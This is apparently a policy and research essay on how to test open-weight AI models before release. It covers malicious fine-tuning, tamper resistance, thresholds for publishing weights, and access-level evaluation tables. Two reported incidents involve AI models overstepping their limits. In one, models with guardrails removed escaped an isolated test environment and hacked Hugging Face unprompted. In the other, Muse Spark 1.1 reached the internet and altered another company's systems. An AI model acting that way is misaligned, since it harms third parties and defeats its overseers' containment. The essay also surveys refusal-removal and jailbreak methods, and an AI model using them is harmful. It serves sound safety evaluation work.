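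Well-defended hosted models show similar differences at much lower attack success rates. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8. A tree search that adapts to the model's replies succeeded in 5.0% to 8.8% of attempts on each model. A single persuasive message succeeded in 7.6% of attempts on Fable 5.1, 3.0% on Opus 4.8 and 0.4% on Fable 5. Fable 5.1 would therefore seem 18 times as vulnerable as Fable 5 in the persuasion test, but about equally vulnerable in the tree search.

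Some attacks draw fewer harmful answers from a model than plain requests do. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of prompt attacks and defences, found that Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of plain requests but to an average of 24.8% across 16 chat attacks. An evaluator who tested only the attacks would have reported less than half the rate at which the model complied with plain requests.

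## What should be measured before weights are published?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can use all four interfaces and fine-tune the model as well. A low attack success rate through a chat API therefore can't show that publication is safe. A more useful measurement is what the model can do once an attacker has removed its refusals and trained it for a harmful purpose.

### From refusal to capability

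For a hazardous task, the chance that an attacker gets useful help is roughly

P(useful help) = P(model complies) × P(help is good enough | model complies).

An ASR mostly measures the first factor. A strict judge captures some of the second, but the requests in these tests are often general questions rather than hard technical problems.

Publishing the weights pushes the first factor towards 1. Prefill and weight editing already defeat most refusals, and fine-tuning usually recovers at least as much as the best prompt attack. OpenAI gave one of its own models a short extra round of training that cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Once refusals are gone, models differ mainly in the second factor, their capability.

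This argument assumes that removing refusals is easy, which isn't true for everyone. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. But they note that one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and repost it for everyone else to download. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

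### Two invented models

Suppose a developer tests two models on a set of hazardous technical tasks. Model A has a 95% ASR under prefill, but completes only 12% of the tasks even after the best fine-tuning attack. Model B has a 3% ASR under chat attacks, but completes 60% of the tasks after fine-tuning. For simplicity, assume that each model is equally capable whenever it complies.

| | Model A | Model B |
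|---|---|---|
| Measured ASR | 95% (prefill) | 3% (chat) |
| Tasks completed after fine-tuning | 12% | 60% |
| Useful help at the tested interface | 0.95 × 12% = 11.4% | 0.03 × 60% = 1.8% |
| Useful help from the published weights | 12% | 60% |

Publishing the weights barely changes an attacker's success rate against A, but raises it from 1.8% to 60% against B. A developer who compared only the two models' success rates before publication would publish B and hold back A. Those rates also come from different interfaces, and B might do just as badly as A under prefill.

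B is the more dangerous release even if most attackers never get past its refusals. Let q be the share of attackers who obtain a copy of B without refusals, and assume that the rest are limited to chat attacks. The average attacker then gets useful help on

q × 60% + (1 − q) × 1.8%

of tasks. This exceeds A's 12% once q is above about 18%. If someone reposts a stripped version of B, q could rise well past that.

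The example applies to harms that require real skill. Almost any model can write an abusive message, so a capability test would not distinguish A from B for that kind of misuse. The comparison also changes if the developer keeps B on its own servers, because the 3% still applies to chat users.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The most detailed published test of this kind concerns gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI call their method malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could collect specialist data but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

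Three versions of a near-final model were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. One was trained only to stop refusing requests. The other two were also trained to perform as well as possible in biology or hacking.

For biology, the team taught gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned. The training data included expert datasets and laboratory protocols in which gpt-oss had to find errors inserted by o3, a stronger hosted model also from OpenAI. The team then compared the trained model with a version of o3 that did not refuse, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

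| Biology test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and the experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below | Within noise of all three |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | 80% | Below | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek |
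| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above |

In the first row, the released model scored about 0% on the long questions because it refused them, while the fine-tuned version outscored the experts. Refusal tests can therefore be misleading, because a developer who tested only the released model would not have learned whether it could answer the questions.

The one-point lead over o3 is probably noise. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which reports tests of the final release version, o3 comes first on that test too. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

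Fine-tuning helped much less with hacking. The team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden string. On harder, professional-level challenges, the gain was within the margin of error, and the model finished 3 points below o3. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed a full attack on any of five simulated networks.

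The original model never refused these hacking tasks, so removing refusals didn't improve its performance. Web access didn't help much either. The fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Other ways of drawing out ability, such as generating several possible next steps and letting the model choose, added at most four points.

The team also estimated what repeated attempts could achieve. They fitted the curve

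success after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and α allows for attempts that tend to fail in the same way. With α = 1, this is the usual formula for independent attempts. By their estimate, the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. Someone searching a copy of a program for flaws could afford that many, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

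### How the results fed into the release

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI first asked whether an attacker could fine-tune it to "High" capability, a threshold in the company's own safety policy. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. This conclusion was supported by the model's scores, which were generally lower than those of o3, a model OpenAI had already judged to be below the threshold.

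The second question was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. OpenAI concluded that it would not, because on most tests at least one existing open model scored close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release the model, but accept that it might add a small amount of biological capability.

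OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models but did not fine-tune those models. It therefore probably underestimated what an attacker could already get from them and overestimated what gpt-oss would add, which makes the comparison cautious in this respect.

### Why this was not a true worst case

Like a measured ASR, a capability score after fine-tuning is a lower bound, because a better attacker might get a higher score. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their agent software simple. They also did not try further pre-training on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

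The hacking results seem especially likely to go out of date. In many of the failures, the model misjudged how long its tools could run, mishandled their output, or gave up on promising approaches too early, problems that have little to do with hacking. Better agent software might fix some of them, and people who downloaded the weights in 2025 can combine the weights with any later tools.

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and raised a different concern, that OpenAI had not published the scores that would count as High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or its reasoning. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not how far those scores were from the threshold.

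METR's review was limited. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. A nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI approval over METR's published account, though METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions. By METR's count, OpenAI implemented 8 of its 17 recommendations, including five of the six most urgent.

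The choice of attacker matters too. METR notes that the study did not cover better-resourced groups, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers should describe the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they run any tests. OpenAI did specify its attacker's skills and budget. Time is harder to account for when weights are public, because an attacker can work on them for years.

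OpenAI's test was in some ways harsher than a real attack would be, because few attackers have OpenAI's training software or private biology datasets. The study is best read as a test against one strong, well-funded attacker in 2025, and it is much better evidence about the risks of release than any refusal rate.

### Who publishes such tests

Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of open-weight language models released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Only OpenAI reported testing its model against tampering. Six developers mentioned selecting training data for safety, sometimes in just a sentence or two. None reported training a model to resist tampering. Some developers may have run tests without publishing them.

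Thinking Machines, an American AI company, published the weights of its Inkling model in July 2026, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company fine-tuned Inkling and a smaller version to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company concluded that the modified models were comparable to existing open-weight models and offered no new help with these tasks. FAR.AI separately tested Inkling in the same areas before the release.

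Thinking Machines gives its conclusions without scores, so readers can't check how close the comparison was. The fine-tuning it describes removed refusals but did not train the models to be better at hacking or biology, which makes it a milder test than OpenAI's. The model card offered little detail for a model with 975 billion parameters, and Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found it much shorter than American labs' usual model cards. With Inkling, Thinking Machines joined OpenAI in reporting such a test but did not set a higher standard.

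### Testing a range of modified models

The framework by Tse and colleagues, published in November 2026, would make tampering tests a normal part of a release. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote it with Z.AI, which develops the GLM models. Under the framework, developers would assess both the model they plan to publish and the range of models others could make from its weights.

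If V(b) is the set of modified models that an attacker with budget b could make, the quantity of interest is

C*(b) = max of C(v) over all v in V(b),

where C(v) is the hazardous capability of version v. C* can only stay level or rise as the budget grows.

Tse and colleagues want the tests to cover much more than fine-tuning, including editing or pruning the weights, steering internal activations, merging the model with another, compressing it, and using it to train a smaller model. Some of these changes are common in ordinary use and can weaken safeguards by accident. Auditors would need full access to the weights to run these tests. Developers would have to repeat the affected tests after a significant change to the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release.

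The results place a model in one of three zones:

- In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights. The remaining risk must be acceptable both for the original model and for likely modified versions, including maliciously fine-tuned ones.
- In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or widens it in stages, for example by starting with vetted researchers or a hosted API.
- In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

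The green-zone condition is the framework's most important requirement because it rules out relying on the original model's refusals. If 60% was too high, Model B would fall in the yellow or red zone regardless of its chat score.

The framework is less precise about how to apply this condition. It distinguishes four kinds of attacker, from ordinary users to groups with resources similar to a developer's, but doesn't specify how much money or time each kind should have in a test. It also leaves the final decision to an overall judgement. Two developers could therefore follow it and reach different conclusions about the same model.

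Its main example of a careful release is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3. Security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI opened the API, and it published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. The example shows that a developer can widen access in stages, but it doesn't mention any tampering tests.

### Can safeguards survive tampering?

Refusals would matter again if attackers couldn't remove them easily. Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to undo through tamper-resistant training. Developers of these defences often report that the safeguards withstand thousands of fine-tuning examples or more. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, even the best withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Models with longer-lasting defences tend to lose much of their general knowledge or fluency.

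The number of training steps can also make a defence sound stronger than it is. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A more useful measure would be the total cost of restoring the dangerous capability, including finding suitable training data. It is still unclear how much of an obstacle the data would be.

Filtering the training data has had better results. The *Deep Ignorance* models, which were trained on filtered data, resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. A filtered model never learns what the hazardous documents contain, so an attacker has to teach it that material from scratch. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also discarded many harmless documents.

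Filtering seems to work best when it covers a whole technical field, and less well for narrow scientific topics or for general tendencies such as toxic language. It may also be a poor fit for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

OpenAI filtered out roughly half of several biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, but not those used for o4-mini, a hosted model with similar general ability. After the same training to remove refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. This is weak evidence against filtering, because half of the data may be enough to learn most of what it contains, and the two models differed in other ways. Still, it shows that a developer can't assume a filter worked without testing the model afterwards.

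Even a thorough filter doesn't stop someone from giving the model the missing information. A filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* could still answer questions about biological threats when the researchers put a relevant text in its prompt. An attacker could do much the same by connecting a model to a search tool, so tests of a filtered model should include web access and documents. Casper and colleagues know of no tamper-resistant defence against supplying information this way. They suspect that a model with no background in a field would be worse at finding and using the right documents, but say that nobody has tested this directly in large models.

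A newer approach tries to lock a capability inside the published weights. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) train a single set of weights that works in two arrangements. Anyone can use the public arrangement, but getting the private one requires a secret key that lists which parts of the network to swap, affecting about 5% of the parameters.

They first train both arrangements on ordinary text. They then teach the private one an extra capability by minimising

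error of the private model on the new data + β × change in the public model's behaviour,

where β sets how strongly the training protects the public model from change. In one test, a model with 180 million parameters recalled all 400 invented biographies with the key and none without it. In another, a model with 650 million parameters learned Spanish only in its private arrangement. The method can add as little as about 5% to the cost of pre-training.

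El Feghali and colleagues report that the lock resists attempts to extract the private capability by fine-tuning. But their models are tiny by current standards, and they used harmless skills as stand-ins for dangerous ones. An attacker with suitable data could also try to teach the public model the missing skill directly. If the key leaked, the developer could not change the lock on copies people had already downloaded.

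Testers can judge all of these safeguards by how far they reduce capability after tampering. If filtering lowered Model B's score after fine-tuning from 60% to 10%, and the score stayed there when testers added web access, B would become a safer release than A. Lowering its chat ASR from 3% to 1% would make almost no difference.

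## Where should the line for publishing weights be drawn?

A tampering test estimates what attackers could do with a published model, but someone still has to decide how much hazardous capability is too much. Let C* be the share of hazardous tasks that a model completes after the strongest tampering its likely attackers could carry out, and let B be the highest C* among models that anyone can already download. The table states four candidate rules in these terms.

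| Rule | Publish the weights if | What would stop publication |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit | C* < L, where L is a fixed limit | A tampering test in which the model reaches L |
| Marginal limit | C* − B ≤ m, where m is the largest permitted increase | The same attacks on the new model and on existing open models, showing a gap above m |
| Tiered or delayed release | C* < L(t), where L(t) rises as defences improve; until then, offer restricted access | A tampering test in which the model reaches the current limit |
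| Release by default | H(low) ≤ V, where H(low) is the lowest credible estimate of the added harm and V is the benefit | Strong evidence of harm that cheaper measures can't prevent |

The rules can give different results for the same model. The invented Model B, for example, completed 60% of tasks after fine-tuning. An absolute limit would block its release if L were 50%, but a marginal limit would allow it if the best existing open model scored 55% and m were 10 points. A tiered rule would keep the model on a hosted service until better defences raised L(t) above 60%. Release by default would allow publication unless someone could show the real-world effect of the extra five points, which can't be determined from a task score alone.

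Any measured C* is a lower bound, so an absolute limit needs a safety margin, and a marginal limit is fair only if testers attack the existing models as hard as the new one. OpenAI considered both kinds of limit before it released gpt-oss.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

The main argument for caution is that nobody can undo a release. A developer who hosts a model can monitor its use, cut off users, update the safeguards and withdraw the model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that the developer can do none of this with downloaded copies. When Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier and repaired the service, but it could not have repaired copies on other people's computers.

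Serious problems can also come to light after a launch. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes how Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta released the model through an API on 9 July 2026 and disclosed the incident on 5 August. It could still restrict or change the model then, but if it had published the weights in July, it could only have warned people. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2.

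A small calculation shows why irreversibility favours waiting. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Publishing it brings 10 units of benefit if it is safe and 500 units of harm if it is dangerous, so the expected value of publishing now is

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 500 = −15.5.

Now suppose that six months of restricted access and further testing would cost 2 units of the benefit, but would reveal the danger four times out of five, in which case the developer never publishes. The expected value of waiting is

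0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 500 = +2.6.

Waiting six months helps only because the developer learns something in that time. If the developer learned nothing and then published anyway, the value would be −17.4, which is worse than publishing at once.

### What openness adds

A supporter of openness can dispute the harm figure of 500, because a new model adds much less harm if attackers can already download a comparable one. With a tenth of the harm, publishing now is worth +7.0 and waiting +7.1, so there is almost no reason to wait. But people who can already download a comparable model also gain less from a new one. If the benefit falls to a tenth as well, publishing now is worth −1.55, which is again a net loss, though a smaller one. Supporters therefore need reasons to think that an additional open model adds more benefit than harm.

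Competition is a fairly good reason to publish weights. A second open model with no new capabilities can still lower prices and give customers an alternative, while adding little for an attacker who already has the first. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, adds that businesses can adapt open models to their own work without showing their data to the developer. By August 2025, developers had shared over 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen models. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* warns that banning Chinese models would invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate, much as US tariffs on Chinese electric cars left American buyers with higher prices and less choice.

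Open weights also let outsiders study a model without its developer's permission, and nearly all published embedding and tampering studies depend on this. Toh and Jain would instead give auditors special access to closed models. That access depends on terms the developer accepts, which can be narrow. METR, for example, reviewed the gpt-oss tests under a nondisclosure agreement and a short deadline. However, much of the embedding and tampering research uses small models, so its need for open weights is a stronger reason to publish small models than the most capable ones.

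Restricting one developer may achieve little if others publish comparable models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and cites a July estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. A US company that kept its weights private might therefore delay attackers by only a few months. That delay could still be useful, because software companies could use the hosted model to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable one. Competition from other developers is also a much weaker objection to a rule that binds every developer.

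Such a rule would be hard to enforce. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that published weights spread worldwide in minutes, so a US ban would stop only legitimate American users. MacCarthy replies that people get models from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on rented cloud servers, both of which US law can reach. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise thinks controls can work after publication if they target the right chokepoints. This argument seems right for very large models, which few people can run on their own hardware, but it is less convincing for small models or for a skilled group that copied the weights before the ban.

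### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026 the disagreement became a public dispute among AI companies. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), it began with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best US models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies it accused of distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

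On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and Palantir. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both offer mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports. By August, the letter had about 270 signatories, including Amazon but not Anthropic.

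Most of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they reject prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is close to release by default.

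Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that stopping US businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. But he thought open models were potentially riskier than closed ones, because developers can't easily monitor them and can't withdraw them. He proposed mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, with less capable models exempt. He said the testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part.

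Neither the letter nor the reply supports a ban, and both favour targeted measures against illicit distillation. They disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, especially in biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while the defence would take years. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* also argues that the balance generally favours attackers, and gives the example of a vaccine that arrives only after many deaths.

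The balance probably differs between fields. A software company can use the same model as its attackers to find a flaw, and can sometimes fix it within days. No one can develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine that fast. This is a reason to set a lower limit for biology than for hacking. For the same reason, delaying publication by a few months would help more against hacking.

Both sides had commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, many other signatories build products on them, and Anthropic sells closed models. Neither document proposes a threshold. The letter does not specify how much harm would justify a restriction or who must demonstrate it. Amodei does not specify what score a model would fail at or what should happen to a model that fails. On the last point, MacCarthy argues that a review is ineffective unless the government bans models that fail it.

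### Tiered release and the case against precaution

Proposals for tiered release offer options between publishing weights and withholding them. One version, which the US telecommunications agency NTIA discussed in its 2024 *Policy Approaches*, is a mandatory staged release in which a developer gradually widens access while studying the effects. According to Toh and Jain, NTIA concluded at the time that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights.

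In *Beyond the Binary* (2025, posted as a paper in February 2026), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue that a model's weights should be published only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be managed. The developer has to supply that evidence, so uncertainty counts against release. In Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, they add that the decision should depend on current conditions as well as on the model's capability, so a model too dangerous to publish today could become acceptable once governments and industry had better defences.

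Toh and Jain's proposal, from September 2026, has three tiers:

- AI for Learning covers models with deliberately limited capability. Anyone could download the weights and use them anonymously.
- AI for Exploration covers research and business use. Users would face registration, identity checks and monitoring that become stricter as capability rises. Some of these models could have open weights.
- Frontier AI covers the most capable models. Only vetted organisations would have access, and nobody could publish the weights.

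An independent body would assess each model's capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and safety record. The model's tier is the highest that any of the four indicates:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, field, purpose and safety).

A model that can act for long periods with delegated authority would therefore move towards the top tier even if its capability scores were moderate. This criterion is hard to apply to open weights because whoever downloads a model decides what tools and freedom to give it. Testers would have to assess the model with the best agent software available.

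The proposal also uses attack results directly. If testers can remove a model's safeguards, the model gets the narrowest access in its tier or moves up a tier until the developer supplies better evidence. But people can strip the safeguards from almost any open-weight model, including a harmless one. Toh and Jain themselves cite researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200. Taken literally, the rule could push a small teaching model out of the tier designed for it. Measuring what the model can do after tampering would avoid this.

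Staged access has a similar limit. Offering the model on a hosted service first can reveal how people misuse it through chat, but it reveals little about what fine-tuning would unlock, because those users can't edit the weights. Developers still need tampering tests before they publish the weights.

The AI Frontiers commentary opposes precaution and argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default, restricting one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. Security companies can also reduce the risk by fixing software flaws, and suppliers can do so by controlling materials for weapons. Strict rules near the frontier would hurt open developers most, because they can't control what others do with their models or predict their liability.

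The disagreement is about whether to act on the low or the high end of an uncertain estimate of harm. Suppose the added harm from a release could be anywhere from 1 to 100 units, and the benefit is 20. A developer who releases by default acts on the low estimate and publishes the weights, while one who follows a strictly precautionary rule acts on the high estimate and withholds them. Strict precaution could block almost any release, because a developer can never prove that a model is harmless. Under release by default, a government that waits for proof of harm may get it only after the weights are public. A capability test is a middle option, because testers can run it before release and it gives a definite result.

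Part of the case against precaution is also out of date. The commentary claimed in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. The Center for AI Safety reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models with their guardrails removed broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face without being told to. If open models stay four to seven months behind, they would reach a similar level between November 2026 and February 2027. However, the commentary's position allows for mandatory outside evaluation and a documented release decision, so in practice it is not very far from Amodei's proposal.

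### How small steps add up

A marginal limit has a problem that appears only over several releases. Suppose the best open model completes 20% of a set of hazardous tasks, and each new release may exceed the current best by 5 points. If every developer uses the full allowance, the score after k releases is

C*(k) = 20% + k × 5 points.

After eight releases, the best open model completes 60% of the tasks, yet each developer can truthfully say that its latest release added only five points. Four developers who each publish twice a year would make eight releases in one year.

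Equal increases in a score can also mean increasingly large increases in danger. If an attack has ten stages and a model completes each independently with probability p, it completes the whole attack with probability p¹⁰. Raising p from 80% to 85% raises the chance of a complete attack from 11% to 20%, while raising p from 90% to 95% raises it from 35% to 60%.

Testers may not notice small increases from one release to the next. With 200 tasks and scores near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between two models is about 10 points either way, or somewhat less if both attempt the same tasks, so a true gain of five points could easily look like no gain. One careless release can also do as much damage as many small increases, because a developer who publishes an untested model that would have scored 60% allows everyone else to publish models that score 65%.

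A defender of the marginal limit can reply that it describes each choice correctly. Once a 55% model is public, withholding a 60% model prevents little harm, regardless of how the first model came to be released. This argument is good for a single developer but poor for a government, whose rule applies to all eight releases and could have stopped the sequence earlier.

Freezing the baseline would stop the drift. The rule would become C* − B(0) ≤ M, where B(0) is the best open model's score on a fixed date and M is the total increase allowed from then on. Since B(0) and M are constants, this is an absolute limit on C* of B(0) + M.

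Another reply is that defences improve too, so a rising score doesn't necessarily mean rising harm. This could justify raising the limit over time, provided that someone measures how much defences have improved, for instance by tracking how quickly companies fix software flaws. If the limit rises only because models have improved, the drift continues.

The interface matters here too, because a hosted model belongs in the baseline only to the extent that attackers can get past its filters. If developers count everything the model could do without filters, they raise B to a level that most attackers can't reach, which lets them publish more.

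An absolute limit for each field therefore seems the better main rule. It needs an exception, because otherwise one careless release would leave careful developers bound by a limit that no longer protected anyone. A regulator could let them match the most capable open model already available but not exceed it. This sets m to zero, so increases can't accumulate from one release to the next, except through measurement error.

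### What governments require in late 2026

The main US federal measure is the White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs the director of the National Security Agency to set a threshold using classified tests of cyber capability. A developer whose model is above the threshold can choose to give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for publishing or releasing a model.

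The order's only trigger is therefore a model's hacking capability, not its jailbreak success rate or biological risks. Because the tests are classified, outsiders can't tell whether the testers remove a model's refusals before testing it.

It is also unclear whether the framework built under this order covers open weights. When officials presented it to companies on 4 August, it applied only to closed US models with leading cyber capabilities, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (2026) also reported the exemption for open models. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include powerful open models. The government still had not published the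 text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The government has used binding powers against hosted models. Khawam reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it temporarily disabled both models worldwide. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) describes an earlier export rule, issued in January 2025 and no longer in force, that covered the weights of the most advanced models but exempted published ones. Under that rule, a developer could have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them for everyone.

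Members of Congress have proposed stronger powers. According to the Center for AI Safety, the Frontier Act would let the government suspend models that pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down covered systems. Developers cannot shut down copies they have published, so the second bill could in effect prohibit open weights for any model it covers. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) warns that courts might treat weights as speech and says any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections. Industry is still lobbying against restrictions. In *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, Dille (2026) reported on 2 December that the Business Software Alliance had appealed to lawmakers. As of October, the government had not put Chinese open-weight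 developers on its trade blacklist over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

The European Union has binding rules for general-purpose models, but they don't forbid publishing weights. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations. Toh and Jain consider this threshold a poor stand-in for capability because training keeps getting more efficient. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks, but the Act sets no maximum attack success rate. An open licence removes some documentation duties for ordinary models but not for those with systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 covers both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues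 note that the code emphasises safeguards and documentation before release because open models are hard to monitor afterwards.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 2023, also apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues say the measures mainly address content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less attention to testing for dangerous capabilities. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI is voluntary but goes much further, calling for a release to be suspended if the model produces a dangerous enough result after tampering.

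## How should evaluations match each level of access?

Developers can offer several kinds of access between keeping a model private and publishing its weights. Each lets attackers do different things, so each needs its own tests.

### Seven levels of access

The table lists the main levels of access that developers offer to their models. At each level, testers should also run the attacks from earlier rows that still apply. A model passes if the amount of useful help attackers get from it, within a stated budget of time, money and attempts, stays below an agreed limit.

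| Level | Object under test | Attacks to test | What a pass would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat product | The finished app, with its hidden system prompt, filters and account monitoring | Published jailbreaks, automated rewriting (PAIR, TAP), best-of-N, multi-turn conversations, text attacks developed on open models | People using this app are unlikely to get harmful help |
| API | The model and the provider's filters, without the app's system prompt | The same attacks at larger scale, plus system messages and earlier assistant turns written by the attacker | Customers who write their own software are unlikely to get it either |
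| API with prefill | The model and filters when a customer writes the start of the answer | Generic prefills, prefills written for each request, and prefills tailored to the model | The model or the filters still stop a harmful answer after an agreeable opening |
| API with log-probabilities | The model and filters, and the numbers the API returns | Searches guided by log-probabilities; steering too, if the API also allows prefill or logit bias | The finer signal did not lead the tested searches to a working attack |
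| Fine-tuning API | The screening of training data, the fine-tuned models and the filters around them | Training on harmful data, on harmful data disguised to pass the screening, and on harmless data | Customers can't easily use the service to build a harmful model |
| Vetted access with fewer safeguards | The less protected model and the process that decides who may use it | Every attack the access allows, plus false applications and stolen accounts | Outsiders can't easily get in, and the remaining safeguards limit what a dishonest partner can do |
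| Downloadable weights | The model alone and the versions others could make from it | Prefill, embedding and activation attacks, weight editing and fine-tuning, with web access and documents | Even a modified model lacks the dangerous capability |

Passing an evaluation at one level of access often doesn't show that the next level is safe, because the system being tested changes. A chat app may be safe partly because of a system prompt that API customers can replace. With a fine-tuning API, customers change the model itself, but the provider still sees their training data and runs the fine-tuned model, so testers have to attack the whole service.

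Vetted access can mean early access or access with fewer filters. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, and kept testing during this preview. Anthropic's vetted partners get Mythos 5 without some of the filters on Fable 5. When vetting replaces filters, testers also have to attack the vetting. If a model helps with 80% of harmful requests and one false applicant in 50 gets through, the vetting provides nearly all of the protection.

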